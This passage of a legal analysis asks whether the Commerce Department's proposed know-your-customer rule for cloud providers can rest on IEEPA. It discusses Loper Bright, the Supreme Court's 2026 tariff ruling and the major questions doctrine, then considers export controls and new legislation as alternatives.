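The reporting duty would be harder to justify under the trade court's approach now that Order 14110, which connected foreign AI training to the cyber emergency, has been revoked. If Commerce issued the duty under Order 13984 alone, it would be asking a court to accept a connection between the two that the order does not make, much as the government did with the hidden drugs.

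A President could fix much of this with a new order explaining how foreign AI training contributes to hacking. If the order treated powerful AI models as a danger in their own right, that would probably be a new threat requiring a new declaration of emergency. Under IEEPA, the President would also have to send Congress a report explaining the threat and why the measures are necessary. Neither step requires a vote in Congress, so a determined administration could take both quickly.

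### Who decides what IEEPA means?

A valid emergency does not give Commerce a power that IEEPA leaves out, even if the measure clearly deals with that emergency. When Commerce published its proposal in January 2024, courts might still have deferred to its view of what IEEPA allows. Under Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently.

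The Supreme Court overruled Chevron five months later, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, but they can't accept it merely because the statute is ambiguous. This matters for the cloud rules mainly where the wording is unclear, such as on whether a foreign manager who owns no shares gives a company's account a foreign "interest".

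Commerce has a partial answer in section 1704 of IEEPA, which lets the President issue regulations "prescribing definitions". Under Loper Bright, Congress may sometimes authorize an agency to define a term. But a court would still decide the limits of that authority, and the Fifth Circuit's ruling on Tornado Cash shows that a definition of "property" can be too broad.

People disagree about whether national security agencies still deserve special treatment. Supporters argue that the executive has secret information and can act faster than a court. In Consarc Corp. v. Iraqi Ministry (1994), an appeals court gave the Treasury's sanctions office even more deference than Chevron required when the office applied its own regulations. IEEPA lets the government show classified evidence to a reviewing judge in private.

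Huang (2026) argues in *Breaking the Black Box* that courts should still defer heavily on military action and other urgent threats to life, but not on the sanctions office's readings of IEEPA. The office began with narrow wartime tasks and has become a broad economic regulator, and its authority comes mostly from statutes. Huang also finds the old approach circular because courts asked the agency that had taken an action whether Congress had authorized it.

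Huang's argument is about the Treasury, but it applies at least as strongly to Commerce's cloud rule. The rule would impose ongoing paperwork duties on an industry, and Commerce has been working on it since 2021, so it can hardly claim that urgency requires a court to defer. Judges may still trust the government's account of how hackers use rented servers, because that is a question of fact. But Commerce should expect little deference on the meaning of "any interest", which is a question of law.

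## What did the Supreme Court's tariff ruling change?

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The ruling matters for the cloud rules because Commerce relies on the same clause of IEEPA, and partly on the same verb, "regulate". Three Justices also applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept an executive claim to a power of great economic or political significance.

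### The doctrine before the ruling

The Court had used the major questions doctrine mainly against domestic agencies. In 2022 it held that a law about "safe and healthful working conditions" did not let the workplace safety agency impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans. In 2023 it held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not let the Education Department cancel $430 billion of debt. The wording of both laws could have covered these actions, but the Court required clearer authorization for powers of that size.

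It was uncertain whether national security laws would get the same treatment. Meyer and Sitaraman (2023), in *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine*, warned that judges, particularly in the lower courts, would second-guess economic foreign policy without the training to do it well. They also doubted that an exception for foreign affairs would solve the problem, because "foreign" and "domestic" are hard to separate. The cloud rule, for example, is aimed at hackers abroad but imposes duties on companies in the United States.

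Ezra (2025) thought such fears were misguided. He identified a line of Supreme Court cases, which he called a "Reverse Major Questions Doctrine", in which the Court gives Presidents broad discretion to interpret statutes on foreign affairs or national security. If he was right, courts would give the government more leeway on the cloud rule than on an ordinary regulation.

### Why "regulate" does not include tariffs

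President Trump's 2025 tariffs were 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on goods from every trading partner. The government collected more than $200 billion from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). It based the tariffs on the President's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign-held property.

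Six Justices rejected this reading. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Court that IEEPA gives the President a long list of powers but never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate securities trading but may not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made the Act partly unconstitutional.

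Roberts wrote that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from IEEPA's other powers because they raise revenue for the Treasury. He was responding to the government's fallback argument that a law letting the President "compel" or "prohibit" a transaction must also allow something in between, such as a tariff.

### How the Justices divided

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) noted on the day of the ruling that all six justices in the majority agreed the text of IEEPA does not permit tariffs. They disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine to reach that conclusion.

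| Justices | Tariffs under IEEPA | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Unlawful | Applies, even in an emergency |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unlawful | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Lawful | Does not apply to foreign affairs, and IEEPA is clear enough anyway |

No majority applied the major questions doctrine to IEEPA. Justice Kavanaugh counted six Justices who would not use it in foreign affairs cases and called its future in such cases "at least an open question". The Regulatory Review concluded in July that the doctrine "appears more tenuous" after the ruling.

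A lower court could still apply the major questions doctrine to the cloud rules. Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, and he said that reversing its presumption "makes little sense when it comes to tariffs". This is a setback for Ezra's theory. But Roberts left room for a different answer on other powers that affect foreign affairs. Tariffs are a special case because the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress alone.

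Justice Gorsuch accepted that the doctrine may have less force where the President has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces, but he quoted two scholars who found that IEEPA has no obvious connection to such powers. On this view, the doctrine would probably apply in full to the cloud rules, since nothing in the Constitution obviously lets a President make American companies check their customers' identities.

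Justice Barrett would require less explicit authorization from Congress. In her view, the major questions doctrine is a way of reading words in context, and Congress can grant a major power without naming it precisely if other clues are strong enough. IEEPA's records clause might be such a clue for customer identification, and there was no comparable clue for tariffs.

### What helps Commerce

The Supreme Court's majority opinion is especially useful to Commerce where it describes each of IEEPA's nine verbs as authorizing a distinct action in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Freshfields had objected in 2021 that a requirement imposed on American cloud companies was far from a normal sanction. The Court's description suggests that the requirement doesn't have to be a sanction, since an American provider that rents a server to a physicist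 in Munich is a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce.

Roberts's sentence offers limited guidance here because he was explaining why "regulate" excludes taxes, and the case involved no dispute over a duty like customer verification. The description also fits poorly when the customer is a start-up in Ohio with no foreign investors.

The Court's reason for rejecting tariffs doesn't apply to the cloud rules either, because a customer check raises no money for the Treasury. Commerce could even revive the government's fallback argument from the tariff case, that the power to prohibit a transaction includes the power to restrict it less severely. IEEPA lets the President prohibit an American company from renting a server to a foreigner, and it lets him act through "licenses". Allowing the rental on condition that the company identifies the customer looks like a milder use of the same power.

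Justice Kagan's opinion supports this. She paired the nine verbs in IEEPA with the eleven kinds of dealing it lists, which gave 99 possible actions. In her view, none of them involves raising revenue. She was comfortable reading the Act to allow import quotas and quarantines, though it mentions neither. A quarantine holds goods back until they are inspected, much as the cloud rule would hold back an account until the provider verifies the customer.

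The majority also declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. The ruling settles even less about the cloud rules, which depend on other parts of the clause, such as the "acquisition" and "use" of property.

### What hurts Commerce

The Court was wary of reading "regulate" too broadly. Roberts wrote that the statute's other eight verbs would be "wasted ink" if the word meant as much as the dissent argued. Commerce would therefore do better to tie each know-your-customer requirement to a specific power. For example, it could base record-keeping on the records clause and the refusal of unverified customers on "prohibit".

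A second problem is how Congress normally grants such powers. The Supreme Court found that Congress delegates tariff power explicitly and with careful limits, such as a cap of 15 percent for 150 days in one statute. Opponents of the cloud rule can similarly argue that Congress wrote a KYC law for banks in 2001 and would have written one for cloud providers if it had wanted to.

This argument has some force, but the pattern is much weaker than it was for tariffs. The Court had several tariff statutes to compare, and allowing tariffs under IEEPA would have let Presidents avoid the limits in all of them. A cloud KYC rule under IEEPA wouldn't undermine the bank law.

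Six Justices thought the tariffs' novelty was telling, since no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century. Before 2021, no President seems to have used it for a customer-identification program across a domestic industry, either.

Commerce can reply that IEEPA has supported detailed regulation of American companies before. The main export control statute lapsed in 2001, and for the next 17 years Presidents relied on IEEPA to keep the export control regulations in force. Those regulations required American exporters to keep records and pay attention to who their customers were. But they concerned goods, software and technology leaving the country, and renting out a server does not move it abroad.

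A more recent comparison is the Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024). This rule, also under IEEPA, prohibits or restricts certain transactions that would give countries of concern, such as China and Russia, access to Americans' sensitive data. The cloud proposal is therefore not the only attempt to regulate the technology industry through the Act. But the data rule is too new to show a long-standing practice. It also focuses on a short list of countries and people connected to them, while the cloud rule would cover customers from other countries too, such as Canada and Germany.

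Opponents will also ask how far Commerce's theory extends. Foreign hackers use email accounts, telephones and rented apartments as well as servers. If IEEPA allows identity checks on every cloud customer because some might be foreign hackers, it might also allow checks on everyone who opens an email account, gets a phone or rents an apartment. The foreign-interest requirement and the need to "deal with" the declared threat impose some limits, but the government could probably make a similar case for checking every email provider's customers.

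The ruling also makes Yoshida, the 1975 decision that upheld President Nixon's import surcharge, a weaker guide to the Act's wording. The Court said that a single, expressly limited opinion from a specialized court had not settled what "regulate" means. Commerce can still cite Yoshida's "reasonable relation" standard.

### Are the cloud rules a major question?

Even a judge who accepts the doctrine would have to decide that the cloud rules are important enough to trigger it. Roberts cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion, and trade deals the government valued at up to $15 trillion. He compared these with $430 billion of student debt, the nearly $50 billion at stake in a case about evictions, and "billions of dollars in compliance costs" for power plants.

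The customer checks would almost certainly cost far less. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that they would affect at most 1,837 firms. For the total to reach $430 billion, those firms would have to spend an average of about $234 million each. Even a total of $2 billion would require about $1.1 million per firm. The largest providers might spend that much, but most of the telecommunications resellers in the upper estimate probably would not.

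A court can consider a power's political significance as well as its cost. Critics could argue that the government would be deciding who may rent a computer anonymously, which affects privacy and speech as well as company budgets. It's hard to know how much weight a court would give this argument. The vaccine mandate was much more politically controversial than a rule about server accounts.

If a court found a major question, it would look for signs that Congress had clearly authorized the rule. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent drew four considerations from earlier cases, and the cloud rules do reasonably well on two of them. IEEPA is prominent and often used, so Commerce is not relying on an obscure provision. Responding to foreign threats is also part of the President's normal work, although the Treasury has more experience than Commerce with identity checks.

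The rules do worse on the other two. IEEPA was passed in 1977, before the cloud industry existed, so it is a doubtful source of authority for a program regulating that industry. The executive branch has read IEEPA this way only since 2021, although Presidents from both parties have done so.

Special measures, the proposed power to cut off a customer or a whole country, have a clearer legal basis than identity checks because IEEPA expressly allows the President to "prohibit" transactions. But barring everyone in a large country from American cloud services could cost the industry far more than identity checks would.

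The same difficulty arises in a hypothetical from the Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court*, in which a future President declares that fossil fuels strengthen foreign adversaries and uses IEEPA to ban imports of gasoline-powered cars. In Cato's view, a ruling for the tariffs would have left no serious legal obstacle to such a ban. That may overstate what the actual ruling prevents, because IEEPA names import bans, while tariffs needed a generous reading of "regulate". Kavanaugh asked how the Court could distinguish tariffs from quotas under the major questions doctrine, since quotas can affect the economy even more, and the majority did not answer.

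Cato is concerned about Presidents who use foreign threats to justify remaking the domestic economy. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a 2026 *Harvard Law Review* note, similarly argues that Presidents traditionally used American economic strength to influence foreigners, but recent ones have cited national security to restructure the economy at home. The cloud rules fall somewhere between these two approaches. They would add a permanent compliance duty to an American industry, but their purpose is to keep foreign hackers off American servers, and they would leave the industry's structure largely unchanged.

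### Export controls as an alternative

Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips shows what the department can do without the cyber emergency. The rule very probably rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which needs no declared emergency or yearly renewal. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named no statute when it announced the rule (BIS, 2026), but the rule amends the export control regulations, and a year earlier BIS had identified the Act as the legal basis for its principal authorities (BIS, 2025).

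According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's license requirement for chips applies when a data center provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China and other restricted countries. Total processing performance measures combined computing speed, and the threshold equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Several data centers count as one if their operator has networked them to work as a whole. Centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or face future export restrictions.

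These conditions give companies a reason to investigate their customers. A data center in Malaysia that wants more American chips will have to find out where its largest clients are headquartered. But the rule concerns only where a corporate customer is headquartered and how much computing power it uses, while the cloud proposal concerns whether any foreigner is behind the account.

Commerce could not easily turn this into a KYC rule for all foreign customers. Export control law applies when an item leaves the country or is transferred abroad, and neither happens to a server in Virginia when someone in Minsk logs in to it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the Bureau has long held that using software on an American server is not an export as long as the foreign user can't download it. The November rule only narrows that position.

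### New legislation

Congress could remove most of these difficulties with a statute like the bank KYC law, and the duty would then continue after the cyber emergency ends. The statute could name cloud providers, set the standard for identifying customers, and set limits on what a provider may ask of Americans. It could also add an exception to the Stored Communications Act so that providers could lawfully report on AI training.

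Lawmakers have shown more interest in extending export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, in 2024 and a new version in January 2026, but neither appears to have become law. The bill would give Commerce firmer authority over access to advanced chips, but it would not create a general duty to identify cloud customers.

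Asking Congress for a KYC law also carries a legal risk for Commerce. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are more skeptical of an agency's claim to a power when Congress has "conspicuously and repeatedly" declined to grant it. One failed bill would probably not matter much. But if Commerce repeatedly failed to get a cloud KYC law and then issued the rule under IEEPA, opponents could cite those failures in court.
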